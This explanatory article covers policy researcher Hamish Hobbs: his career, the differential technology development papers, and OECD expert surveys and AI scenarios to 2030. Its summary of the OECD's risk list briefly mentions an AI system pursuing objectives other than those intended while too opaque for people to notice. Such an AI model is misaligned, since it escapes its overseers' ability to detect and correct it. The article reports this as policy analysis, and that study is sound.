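# Hamish Hobbs on differential technology development, AI foresight and international AI governance

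## Hamish Hobbs's career and published work

Hamish Hobbs is a policy researcher who studies how governments can prepare for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and other new technologies that might cause very large-scale harm. He has advised the Australian and British governments, held a research post at Oxford University and worked for several years at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body through which mostly wealthy democracies compare and coordinate policies. By April 2026 he was Director of AI Policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank in London. He and four co-authors have argued that societies can reduce risk by influencing the order in which technologies arrive, an approach they first called differential technology development. For the OECD, he has worked on expert surveys and scenarios of where AI may be heading.

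### Career

Hobbs studied at the University of Western Australia, where he took two bachelor's degrees, one in geography and the other in politics and international relations, according to his 2023 OECD speaker profile. He later advised the Prime Minister of Australia from within the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, and the UK government's Office for AI. The Org, an online staff directory, lists his title in the UK role as International Policy Adviser. His published biographies don't give dates for either role.

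He was a Research Scholar at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where he worked on the governance of emerging technologies and on long-term risks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the institute in 2005, and it closed in 2024, after Hobbs had left. His biographies list the Oxford post before his move to Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors and makes grants, and The Org dates his work as an adviser to the OECD from November 2021.

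Longview Philanthropy placed Hobbs, then its employee, in the OECD's Strategic Foresight Unit, part of the Office of the Secretary-General. Strategic foresight is the structured study of several possible futures to test current policy, without predicting which will happen. Longview's staff profile, *Hamish Hobbs*, says his project was on how the OECD could better help states manage long-term, extreme risks. According to The Org, he also became an OECD consultant in January 2022 and joined the OECD's network of AI experts in July 2023.

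He came to lead one of the OECD's "horizontal" initiatives, projects that cut across its departments. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where Hobbs is an affiliate, calls it Anticipating and Managing Emerging Global Transformations. Workshop notes that the OECD (2023) produced in March of that year refer to an initiative on "Emerging Global Existential Risks", apparently an earlier title for the same project. The initiative covered much more than AI. According to the OECD's *Anticipating and managing emerging global transformations*, the Strategic Foresight Unit also supported work on biotechnology, a framework for managing emerging critical risks, and a map of the multilateral institutions and instruments already dealing with global risks from new technologies.

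That last strand is close to the work of his present employer, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR). *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (2023), a guide for British policymakers from CETaS, a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, describes CLTR as an independent think tank with a mission to transform global resilience to extreme risks.

### Publications and his part in them

Nearly all of this work has several authors or carries an institution's name, and Hobbs's share varies from one item to the next.

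- September 2022, co-author. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, set out the case for attending to the relative timing of technologies. Hobbs is the second of five authors, after Jonas Sandbrink, then a doctoral researcher at Oxford, and before Jacob Swett, Allan Dafoe and Anders Sandberg. It appeared as a preprint, a paper in circulation before peer review. Hobbs posted the public announcement himself, and in it Sandbrink and colleagues note that he did most of his part while at the Future of Humanity Institute.
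- July 2024, co-author. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, published the peer-reviewed version in the journal *Science and Public Policy*, with the same five names in the same order.
- November 2024, contributor to the process behind the report. The OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (2024) names no individual authors. It draws on the Expert Group on AI Futures, which the Strategic Foresight Unit ran jointly with the OECD's AI policy staff. Hobbs presented to that group and was a member of it, but no particular passage of the report is traceable to him.
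- February 2026, lead author. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, described four courses that AI progress might take. Hobbs is first of six authors, and the acknowledgements state that he drafted the paper, in close collaboration with four OECD colleagues. Sandbrink, by then at the UK's AI Security Institute, is among the outside experts whom the authors thank.

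The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's proposals on international institutions and AI crises belong with these, although an organisation's proposals are not necessarily those of its policy director.

These publications rest on different kinds of evidence. The 2022 and 2024 papers are conceptual. Such a paper can define a term, draw distinctions that earlier writers blurred, and use historical cases to show that something is possible. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that foreseeing a technology's effects and altering its timing are both "sometimes viable", and a few well-documented cases are enough to support that claim. Showing how often such attempts succeed would require counting the failures too, because authors who look for examples of an approach that worked will usually find some. Peer review tests whether the argument is coherent and the cases are sound, but it doesn't make the cases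 a representative sample.

An expert survey records what a particular group believed at a particular time, and where its members disagreed. In the survey behind the 2024 report, members of the expert group scored possible future risks, benefits and policy solutions for importance and for "actionability", meaning how much a group of like-minded countries could achieve if they had the political will. When the group discussed early results in September 2023, several members pointed out limitations. Some told the OECD (2024) that people favour what they already know, and suspected that AI safety had scored well partly because it is a graspable idea. The same habit might explain why risks scored as somewhat more important than benefits. Others pointed out that the questions dealt mainly with the size of AI's effects and much less with their speed, although a society can respond better to a gradual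 change than to an abrupt one of the same size. They also warned against reading a low actionability score as a low priority, since a problem can be urgent and hard to act on. A wide spread of scores on an item is still informative, because it shows that a government cannot cite "the experts" on that point.

Hobbs and colleagues built their four scenarios from published research, expert interviews, foresight methods such as horizon scanning (a systematic search for early signs of change), and extrapolation of past trends. They call the scenarios plausible futures "intended to inform policy discussions, not predictions", and attach no probabilities to them. A minister can therefore use them to test whether a policy would still make sense if AI progress stalled or sped up, but not to judge which is more likely. Hobbs and colleagues do make one substantive claim, that the evidence was too weak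 to rule out any of the four scenarios. Their analysis of AI capabilities stops at October 2025, however, and evidence available a year later might rule out a plateau. According to the OECD, the paper contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026, a survey of the science of AI risk by a large international panel of experts.

A policy proposal is a prediction that a certain body or procedure, if governments set it up, will reduce a certain danger. Until somebody tries it, most of the evidence comes from analogies with other fields, and those need checking. In 2023, OECD experts argued over a popular analogy between AI and nuclear weapons. One objected to it because the harm from AI is invisible and part of ordinary life. Others replied that radiation is invisible too, and asked for a clear account of how the two technologies are alike and how they differ. Asking for that account is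 more useful than objecting on the grounds of visibility, since a treaty model can fail to carry over for other reasons, such as how easily inspectors can count the thing they are meant to control.

### Bostrom's principle and differential progress

The central idea of the 2022 paper dates from 2002, when Bostrom proposed "differential technological development" in an article on existential risks, meaning threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. New technology can create such threats or remove them. Bostrom proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. According to *Differential progress*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, he offered this as an alternative to slowing technological progress as a whole, which some people had concluded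 was needed. A general slowdown would delay vaccines as well as engineered viruses, while Bostrom's approach would speed up the vaccines and hold back the viruses.

The obvious objection is that nobody is in a position to steer research, because science has many funders in many countries, and if one drops a line of research, another will pick it up. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that outstrip human intelligence, discusses a similar objection, which concludes that cutting funds will neither stop progress nor prevent its dangers. Bostrom grants much of it. He proposes a "technological completion conjecture": as long as scientific and technological effort does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.

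The principle concerns the order and timing in which technologies arrive, which matter even if, as the conjecture holds, the same technologies are developed in the end. Suppose a dangerous capability is due in ten years and the defence against it in fifteen, which leaves the world unprotected for five years. Bringing the defence forward to year eleven, or delaying the danger until year fourteen, would cut that gap to one year. Bostrom adds that it also matters who develops a technology and in what context, and that funders can influence these circumstances by turning their "spigots on or off".

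A stronger assumption, that inventions arrive in much the same order whatever anyone does, would defeat the principle. People believe it for two different reasons. The first is competition. If rivals will develop the dangerous technology on schedule anyway, a single country's restraint changes only who gets there first. That country can still speed up the defence, so competition weakens only the case for delaying dangerous technology. The second reason is that some protective technologies build on the hazardous ones, and a researcher may be unable to develop the remedy until the threat exists to be studied. Delaying the threat then delays the remedy by the same amount, so the gap between them doesn't change. Each reason holds for some technologies but not others, so the dispute has to be settled case by case.

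In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon extended the idea beyond technology by recommending "differential intellectual progress", which also covers scientific and philosophical work. Applied to AI, it meant that research on making AI systems safe should outpace research on making them capable. "Differential progress" is the broadest term and covers any advance that lowers risk, including better institutions. Bostrom also broadened his usage. By 2009 he counted "methods, techniques and institution design principles" as technology, and by 2019 he also included ideologies and memes, which made his principle more or less the same as differential progress. The broader principle is harder to apply. A funder can say which grants would delay a particular virus technique, but it is much harder to say what would delay an ideology, or whether anyone should have that power.

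The physicist Michael Nielsen has approached the same difficulty through incentives. Nielsen (2024) reports growing interest in the principle in connection with synthetic biology and artificial superintelligence, and he sees the main problem as aligning a liberal society's values and institutions, including markets, with the principle. In a market, customers pay for what they want now, which seldom includes protection against a hazard that does not yet exist.

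### Responsible innovation

Until 2022 most of this discussion took place among people already worried about existential risk. Sandbrink, Hobbs and their co-authors wanted to bring it to a wider research and policy audience, and believed theirs was the first academic article to attempt a comprehensive statement of the principle. They addressed the article to the field of responsible innovation, which tries to steer new technologies towards social goals during their development.

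*Are Permissionless Innovation and Responsible Innovation Compatible* (2017), an essay on the technology policy blog Technology Liberation Front, characterises responsible innovation by its concern with "baking-in" values and design choices before a product reaches the public. The essay compares this with permissionless innovation, which lets developers proceed unless someone shows a serious harm, and with the opposing precautionary principle, which makes them wait until they can show that the harm is unlikely or tolerable. Safe-by-design, an engineering approach, builds partly on responsible innovation. *Adopting Safe-by-Design in Science and Engineering Academia* describes its aim as keeping safety an active concern throughout a technology's life, including the early stages when its wider effects are still uncertain.

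Both approaches mostly focus on improving one technology at a time, which the original abstract of *Differential technology development* (2022) identifies as the gap. A designer who works only on a coal plant can make it cleaner, but would miss the possibly larger gain from a solar panel that makes the plant unnecessary. Hobbs and his co-authors therefore proposed looking across a whole portfolio of technologies for cases where one reduces the risk from another. They considered calling this "responsible innovation sequencing" before settling on a name close to Bostrom's.

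The claim became more modest as the paper moved towards publication. The 2022 version had "a responsible innovation principle" in its subtitle and mentioned potential catastrophic risks from synthetic biology and AI in its abstract. The revised preprint has "an innovation governance consideration" in its subtitle and omits the word "catastrophic" from its abstract. It also adds a sentence explaining that the approach does not replace broader responsible innovation governance, and that any options it generates should then be assessed more holistically. The journal version replaces Bostrom's phrase with "risk-sensitive innovation".

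## The argument for choosing which technologies come first

In their original abstract, Sandbrink and colleagues address their proposal about the timing of technologies to governments, which fund research and regulate its products, and to philanthropic funders and companies.

### Four categories of technology

The paper sorts technologies by their effect on a risk. Hobbs's co-author Anders Sandberg later wrote his own chapter, *Speeding up to slow down disasters?*, which draws partly on the preprint and gives examples of most of these categories.

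- A **risk-increasing technology** causes harm gradually, as fossil fuel power does, or makes a catastrophe possible, as nuclear weapons do.
- A **safety technology** modifies the dangerous technology. Carbon capture removes emissions from a fossil fuel plant, and permissive action links are locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon.
- A **defensive technology** limits the harm without modifying the dangerous technology. Sandberg's example is car safety equipment, though a critic could call an airbag part of the car. A vaccine against an enhanced virus is a clearer case.
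- A **substitute technology** offers similar benefits at lower risk, as solar power does for coal.

Each category of technology depends on different people. A safety technology works only if whoever runs the dangerous technology adopts it. The American military resented permissive action links, and Sandberg notes that the locks spread slowly and that officers may have deliberately set the codes to a string of zeros. A vaccine doesn't need the cooperation of whoever makes the virus. A substitute needs customers, so its adoption depends more on price than on goodwill.

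Hobbs and his co-authors use low-emission energy as their model case. Governments and companies kept improving solar panels for decades while solar power still cost more than fossil fuels. The price of a solar module has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total volume shipped, a pattern called Swanson's law, so ten doublings cut the price to about a tenth. Early purchases therefore make solar power cheaper than coal sooner, even if the first buyers overpay.

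Climate change is an easier case, however, because warming builds up over decades and a substitute that arrives late still prevents later emissions. In a pandemic or a nuclear war, a defence that arrives after the event cannot help its victims. Scientists had also established how fossil fuels cause warming before governments spent large sums on alternatives, whereas nobody can have that much evidence about a technology that does not yet exist.

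### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a risky technology arrives in year 5, the defence against it arrives in year 8, and each unprotected year carries a 2% chance of disaster. The chance of getting through all three years safely is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or 94.1%, so the gap carries a 5.9% chance of disaster. In general, an annual risk of *h* over a gap of *g* years gives a total risk of 1 − (1 − *h*)^*g*.

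| | Risky technology arrives | Defence arrives | Unprotected years | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | Year 5 | Year 8 | 3 | 5.9% |
| Defence two years earlier | Year 5 | Year 6 | 1 | 2.0% |
| Risky technology two years later | Year 7 | Year 8 | 1 | 2.0% |
| Both two years later | Year 7 | Year 10 | 3 | 5.9% |

Delaying both technologies only moves the same danger to a later date.

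The example assumes that nothing protects people until the defence arrives, which is often too pessimistic. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a similar mismatch, in which important changes in AI reach users faster than anyone can assess them and respond. It adds that this alone doesn't show that safeguards are inadequate, because existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour.

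Two models also suggest that a general slowdown can do damage, although it looks harmless in the last row of the table. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), defenders can use the newest science, while the offensive threat comes from small organisations that trail the frontier by a fixed number of years, *T*. If science advances at a rate *g* each year, the ratio of defensive to offensive capabilities rises with (1 + *g*)^*T*. With a 20-year lag, growth of 4% a year puts the frontier at 2.2 times the small organisations' level, and growth of 2% puts it at only 1.5 times. Slower science therefore shrinks the defenders' lead. AI could also shrink it by giving small organisations access to some of the newest capabilities. If AI gave them access to all of those capabilities, faster science would no longer help the defenders.

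The other model, in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), concerns the pace of AI development. A ceiling on risk can raise the total danger if safety research is weak, because development slows so much that the lower monthly risk lasts for many more months. When safety research was a quarter as productive as in the fitted model, the ceiling raised the chance of catastrophe by 20.1 percentage points, although the comparison depends on modelling conventions. The same can happen in the worked example, where halving the annual risk to 1% but stretching the gap to seven years gives a 6.8% chance of disaster.

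### Foreseeing effects and changing the timing

To apply the approach, someone has to foresee or recognise what a technology will do and be able to speed up or delay its arrival. Sandberg's cases include successes and failures at both.

When Havelock Ellis asked Hiram Maxim whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, Maxim replied that it would make war impossible. Soviet military censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no use for it. American engineers translated the work and used it for the stealth bomber.

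Sandberg sees better prospects where the danger comes from a technology's defining feature. Physicists could tell that a nuclear weapon would be far more powerful than conventional ones long before anyone built it, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. Steady trends also help. Because the cost of reading DNA keeps falling, he expects that keeping a genome private will eventually become almost impossible. Where a technology spreads slowly, as cars did, engineers can study the accidents and respond. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, also finds that societies have managed risks better when they understood the causal mechanism, even if the technology was new.

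A rough calculation can sometimes settle whether research raises or lowers risk. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Kevin Esvelt and Jonas Sandbrink on Risks from Biological Research*, the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt considered the search for wild viruses that could cause pandemics, which researchers defend as a way to prevent natural outbreaks. He supposed that a given virus has a 1-in-100 chance of jumping to humans this century, and that publishing its genome creates a 1% chance each year that someone will build and release it. Over a century, publication would then cause about one deliberate pandemic on average and prevent at most a hundredth of a natural one. His inputs are guesses, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of 100 to reverse the conclusion.

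The evidence on timing is stronger for speeding technologies up than for stopping them. In the 1990s the US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption, and failed because code is easy to copy. The 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons has held up better, and so have national bans on human reproductive cloning. Sandberg concludes that bans can work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single authority decides and enforces. He adds that none of the bans was fully effective. He attributes the success of the cloning bans to very low demand, so they are weak evidence that bans work.

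The best-known accelerations are the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which probably brought the atomic bomb and the moon landing forward by a decade or more. Sandberg considers them poor precedents because a superpower paid for each out of national rivalry. A more useful precedent is the development of replacements for CFCs, the refrigerants and propellants that damaged the ozone layer. Governments agreed to phase out CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* reports that CFC production and consumption fell by more than 80% within a decade. The study compared possible CFC substitutes with chemicals that had similar industrial uses but no connection to ozone. The results suggest that the treaty increased patents on substitutes by about 400% and scientific articles by about 500%.

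That comparison is better evidence than most historical anecdotes because it estimates what would have happened without the treaty. But Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, reports that work on alternatives from the 1970s onwards also made regulation easier to agree on, and that the manufacturer DuPont supported regulation partly because it expected to profit from substitutes. Governments were therefore speeding up work that industry had already begun.

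Sandberg also gives a statistical reason to prefer acceleration. To stop a dangerous project, everyone able to start it must hold back. If 20 laboratories each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. This problem is called the unilateralist's curse. A protective project benefits from the same effect, because it needs only one willing funder out of 20.

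### Objections and replies

**A technology's effects are hard to foresee early on.** The historian of science David Collingridge argued that while a technology is new and easy to change, nobody knows enough about its effects. By the time the effects are clear, people and businesses depend on it and change is difficult. This dilemma means the paper's two conditions, the ability to foresee effects and the ability to intervene, may never be met at the same time.

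One answer is to build defences that are useful whatever happens. Sandbrink favours systems for detecting pathogens and better protective equipment, because they help against natural, accidental and deliberate pandemics. Another is to let a technology spread gradually. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) argues that slow scaling gives a society time to learn about a technology and to reduce harms that become harder to fix at large scale. These answers are most convincing where a technology has a few direct effects. Sandberg himself says that the approach is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies such as AI.

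**One technology can both raise and lower risk.** Nielsen (2024) makes this criticism in detail in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*. A missile shield looks defensive, but a country that feels safe behind one may be more willing to strike first. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who withholds it from the other side. Bostrom's 2002 article listed surveillance and superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting, although many people see surveillance as a tool of tyranny and superintelligence as a major danger.

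Medical research raises the same problem. Sandbrink points out that scientists now engineer viruses to deliver gene therapies and vaccines, and that some of their methods would also work on pandemic pathogens. Suppose such research brought the defence in the worked example forward by two years, but raised the danger in the remaining unprotected year from 2% to 6%. The total risk would be slightly higher than with no intervention.

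The revised preprint reduces the difficulty by focusing on whether a technology lowers a specific risk, a question experts can often answer. Somebody must still weigh that benefit against any other risks the technology creates. Substitutes need the same scrutiny. After the Stockholm Convention banned 12 highly toxic, long-lasting pollutants, inventors appear to have turned to chemicals outside the treaty that had similar properties. Nielsen recommends regular re-evaluation by independent assessors with different backgrounds, which seems a minimum for any funder who uses these categories.

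**Rivals may not wait.** Suppose one country delays the risky technology from year 5 to year 7, but a competitor develops it in year 6. The gap then shrinks to two years instead of one, and the chance of disaster is 4.0%. The delay still helps, but the country that waited bears the whole burden and may fall behind. Hobbs and his co-authors concede much of this in a passage of the preprint quoted in *Thinking Out Loud*, a forum post on safety technologies. They write that delay may be difficult unless one actor, or a few that coordinate, lead progress. They think international organisations may have the most leverage over technologies that affect global power.

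Rivals do not always race, though. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models two states that can deploy a technology before learning to make it safe. If they are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard leaves the risky technology unused unless it catches up. Sanctions can also reduce unsafe behaviour. In the simulations in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, slowing down unsafe developers generally did so even when the sanctions were inefficient, though very efficient sanctions sometimes suppressed useful innovation when the risk was low.

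Speeding up defences avoids the problem of rivalry only where a good defence is possible. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defences against advanced AI, because they would have to block every kind of weapon of mass destruction. The paper by Hobbs and his co-authors makes the smaller claim that reducing one risk is worthwhile even if others remain.

**Safety work can speed up the risky technology.** Researchers developed training from human feedback partly to make AI systems follow people's intentions, but it also made chatbots much more useful and easier to sell. Developers may also respond to better safety by taking more risk, as a driver with good brakes may drive faster. In the worked example, the chance of disaster is 2.0% if research brings only the defence forward, from year 8 to year 6, but 4.0% if the same research also brings the risky technology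 forward from year 5 to year 4. If it brings both forward by two years, the gap is still three years and the research doesn't reduce the risk.

Safety work therefore reduces the danger as long as it speeds up the protection more than the hazard. Funders can apply this by preferring projects that do little to make the risky technology more capable. Some people who favour faster progress would not see this acceleration as a drawback, since most risky technologies are valuable and they want safe versions of them. That is a good reply for cars, but a weaker one where safety work makes a product look safe enough to sell without reducing the worst danger.

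### Changes between versions and the forum announcement

The revised preprint and the journal article make a more modest overall claim than the 2022 original, but they cover a wider range of measures. The 2022 abstract says it may be beneficial to "delay" risk-increasing technologies, whereas the later abstracts say "delay or halt". The 2022 abstract also says the approach may be useful "even late in the diffusion of a harmful technology". Both later abstracts omit this claim, although they keep low-emission energy as the leading example, which is a response to a harmful technology that had already spread around the world.

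The 2024 title uses the new name "risk-sensitive innovation", but the journal article's keywords still include "differential technological development". The article abbreviates the new name to RSI, which AI researchers also use for recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI).

Hobbs announced the preprint on the EA Forum on 12 September 2022 and asked for feedback. The forum's index of posts on the subject lists the announcement with a vote score of 65 and no comments. The authors had considered the name "differential progress", but they wanted a term that suited the literature on responsible innovation. They also saw merit in extending the idea beyond technology.

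Hobbs's forum profile shows two comments on other matters. In one, he gives advice on careers in the Australian public service. In the other, about a draft conflict-of-interest policy, he suggests a "pub test" of whether the patrons of an average pub would find a decision legitimate or fishy.

### Later uses

The idea has had most influence in biosecurity, which was Sandbrink's field. His doctoral thesis, *Panoptic dual-use management* (2023), borrows from methods for cutting carbon emissions and treats the potential for misuse as a burden that research imposes on everyone else. He suggests that funders score virology projects for this risk and use the score to break ties between proposals that are close to getting funded. This would shift research towards safer projects without banning any field. The course Biosecurity Fundamentals later set the preprint as reading, and a recording for its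 students dates from January 2025.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a related idea called "d/acc" in 2023. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. *Beyond Defensive Technology*, a forum post, lists his idea and the 2022 paper as separate theories of defensive technology. Buterin wants defences that do not concentrate power, whereas Hobbs and his co-authors rely on international organisations for the hardest cases. A distributed network of air filters would fit both approaches, but a global agency with the authority to halt research would conflict with Buterin's.

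In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic restricted access to its new model Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. It released a model of the same class for general use on 9 June, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic (June 2026) announced in "Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5". Defenders therefore had about two months' head start. Nothing suggests that the paper prompted the decision, but the sequence matches its recommendation, with the same kind of model as both the hazard and the defence.

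It is uncertain how much those two months helped defenders. In "Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?" (June 2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found that the model was much better at exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical gain in finding them was unclear. Defenders have to find a flaw before they can repair it, so the model improved most clearly at the skill that attackers need more. Organisations outside the programme also benefited from the head start only if they installed updates to software that a participant had repaired.

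## Expert surveys and scenarios for the OECD

In their papers on timing, Hobbs and his co-authors ask governments to act on a technology's effects before it arrives, which requires foresight. At the OECD, Hobbs worked with two foresight methods, surveying a large group of experts on what matters most and writing scenarios of what AI might be able to do by 2030.

### The Expert Group on AI Futures

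The group first met in July 2023. The OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Concept Note* (2023) set out its task: to advise governments on possible milestones in advanced AI, on medium- to long-term benefits and risks, and on policies that could shape them. The group began with 54 members from at least 21 countries and had more than 65 by June 2024. Its co-chairs were the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Francesca Rossi of IBM and Michael Schönstein, a German government official. Members worked at Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta, at universities and ministries, and at campaigning organisations such as Access Now. One member was Jess Whittlestone, then head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which Hobbs later joined.

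Members met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants report a discussion but not who said what. The OECD summaries therefore don't identify which opinions, if any, were Hobbs's. Members disagreed from the start about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks, and about how much attention it deserves while narrower systems already affect people. Some also thought governments tend to regulate hypothetical harms too early. The group agreed to respect such disagreements rather than force a consensus.

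### The 2023 survey

OECD staff compiled 131 items (43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 policy solutions) from research, earlier events and members' suggestions. From August 2023, members scored each item from 0 to 10 for importance and actionability. For importance, a 6 meant an important issue but not one of the most important, and a 10 meant the most important issue of all for governments. For actionability, the OECD suggested looking 10 to 20 years ahead. A 10 meant that like-minded countries could almost certainly deal with the item by themselves, and a 5 meant that success might be partial, uncertain or unusually costly.

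The two scores place each item in one of four groups:

- **Policy opportunities** score high on both scales. Staff first called them "low-hanging fruit".
- **Heightened attention needed** covers items that are important but hard to act on.
- **Nice to haves** are easy to act on but matter less.
- **Not high priority** covers items that score low on both scales. The original label was "not worth it".

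The OECD calculated a measure of variance for every item to find the topics most in need of debate, because an average can hide sharp disagreement. If four experts score one item 5, 5, 5 and 5 and another 0, 0, 10 and 10, both items average 5 and appear at the same point on the chart. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 0 for the first item and 25 for the second.

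On the importance scale, members had to weigh the size of an effect and its probability together, so a score of 8 could mean a moderate harm that is almost certain or a catastrophe that is very unlikely. The variance in scores cannot show which was meant. A government would prepare for the moderate harm with routine regulation and for the catastrophe with emergency plans.

At the group's second meeting, in September 2023, Hobbs turned the early results into two futures, one desirable and one undesirable. He used items that ranked in the top 20% for importance and fell in the top half of the actionability scale. In the desirable future, governments control the training and use of high-risk models, good technical tools exist for making AI safe, countries cooperate, and the benefits reach most people. Democratic institutions and an informed public keep power in check. In the undesirable future,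 nobody governs high-risk models, the safety tools are missing, and malicious people often misuse AI. Countries compete by cutting corners on safety, and a small group takes most of the benefits and power.

Hobbs explained that these futures would become scenarios for the November meeting, where members would look for policies that lead towards the first and away from the second. His filter makes sense for that purpose, because ministers would have no useful policies to choose from for a danger that nobody can reduce. But it drops the items that are important and hard to act on, which the OECD had marked for heightened attention, so a reader who saw only the two futures might conclude that every serious danger from AI has a workable remedy.

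The experts generally liked the survey but criticised its bias towards familiar ideas and its neglect of speed. The OECD promised to address the first complaint by working more with concrete scenarios and the second by making forecasts with dates. Some members also found the questionnaire too long for a wider audience. Some wanted to repeat it later to see whether opinions had changed, which the OECD agreed only to consider. Others suggested the Oxford Process, in which scholars debate a controversy until they agree on a fair description of their disagreement. The OECD replied that members would be able to check draft reports for fairness.

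Members also argued that funding and adoption should have a separate score. This is a good criticism, since a technically simple remedy still fails if nobody funds or uses it, and a single actionability score cannot show which obstacle the experts were considering.

By June 2024 the OECD had prepared the promised forecasting exercise with Hypermind, a forecasting company. AI experts would estimate the probability of future benefits and risks, and the OECD would compare their answers with those of "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction who need not know much about AI. The OECD had not used this method before and treated it as an experiment.

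### The 2024 report

By then the OECD had listed 21 benefits, 38 risks and 66 policy options, and it selected ten of each for its November 2024 report. The main themes of the two future scenarios reappear in the report, which is the clearest sign of Hobbs's part in the process.

The OECD's *AI’s potential futures*, a summary of the report, lists several risks that bear directly on safety. AI can make cyberattacks more sophisticated and reduce the skill they require. Companies and countries may race to develop AI and neglect testing. A system may pursue objectives that differ from what people intended, and it may be too opaque for anyone to notice. Failures in hospitals, power grids or financial markets could cause deaths and financial losses. Regulators may struggle to keep up. The remaining risks are disinformation, concentrated power, invasive surveillance and greater inequality.

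Six of the ten policy priorities answer these safety risks fairly directly:

- clear rules on who is liable when AI causes harm
- "red lines" that prohibit some uses altogether
- disclosure of how developers built and tested their systems
- risk management throughout a system's life
- international cooperation to reduce racing
- more money for safety research

The red lines are the most contentious. The OECD published the report on 14 November 2024, and at a meeting of the group that day, one expert warned that such bans could also block useful applications.

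The ten benefits include faster science and better forecasting, both of which could also help with safety. Reducing poverty and inequality is another benefit, but greater inequality is also one of the ten risks. The OECD explains that the outcome depends on how widely the gains are shared. In its summary, it also cites estimates of economic growth ranging from a 1–7% rise in world output by 2033 to a speculative tenfold increase over several decades if AGI arrives. Because this range is so wide, a government needs to know what AI will be able to do before it can plan for the economic effects.

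### Four trajectories to 2030

The group had been moving towards that question. In June 2024 some members wanted a separate line of work on AGI, which some experts and company leaders expected by 2027. Others thought AGI already received too much attention, partly because it helps large companies raise money. One member proposed studying "mediocre futures", in which a few abilities improve dramatically while old faults such as hallucination (confident false statements) remain. In November 2024 the OECD recorded support for scenarios of how AI capabilities might develop, and its agenda for the group's March 2025 meeting included a "deep dive" on the subject (OECD, 2025).

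Hobbs and colleagues did what those members asked for in a paper published in February 2026. They interviewed nine specialists in computer science and robotics, and the Expert Group reviewed the draft scenarios. The scenarios describe AI using the OECD's capability indicators, which rate nine abilities from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. The scores for each scenario are hypothetical and apply to the best systems in 2030.

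| Ability | Late 2024 and Progress Stalls | Progress Slows | Progress Continues | Progress Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition (checking one's own reasoning) and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
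| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The starting scores describe AI in late 2024, but the paper presents each change as relative to 2025. The baseline therefore leaves out any improvement during 2025.

In the **Progress Stalls** scenario, AI in 2030 closely resembles AI in 2025. It completes short, well-defined tasks quickly, but it still hallucinates and needs people to give it detailed instructions and check its work. Hobbs and colleagues compare this to passenger aircraft, whose speed levelled off at about 500 knots after 1960. As evidence for a stall, they cite signs that larger models were bringing smaller gains. OpenAI charged 15 times as much for the output of GPT-4.5 as for that of the older GPT-4o, yet users did not prefer it in a large public comparison. However, GPT-4.5 did better on many benchmarks, and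 researchers are likely to find at least some improvements in five years. The aircraft comparison is weak, because engineers knew that drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, and nobody has identified a similar barrier for AI.

In the **Progress Slows** scenario, AI becomes a dependable assistant for well-defined computer tasks that take people hours or days, but it learns little after release, and robots remain mostly in controlled settings. The precedent is antibiotic discovery, which slowed after the 1960s once researchers had exhausted the easier finds. The main argument for this scenario is cost, because each generation of OpenAI's GPT models used about 100 times as much computing power as the last. However, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed result about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. Five more years at that rate would cut the requirement by a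 factor of about 180.

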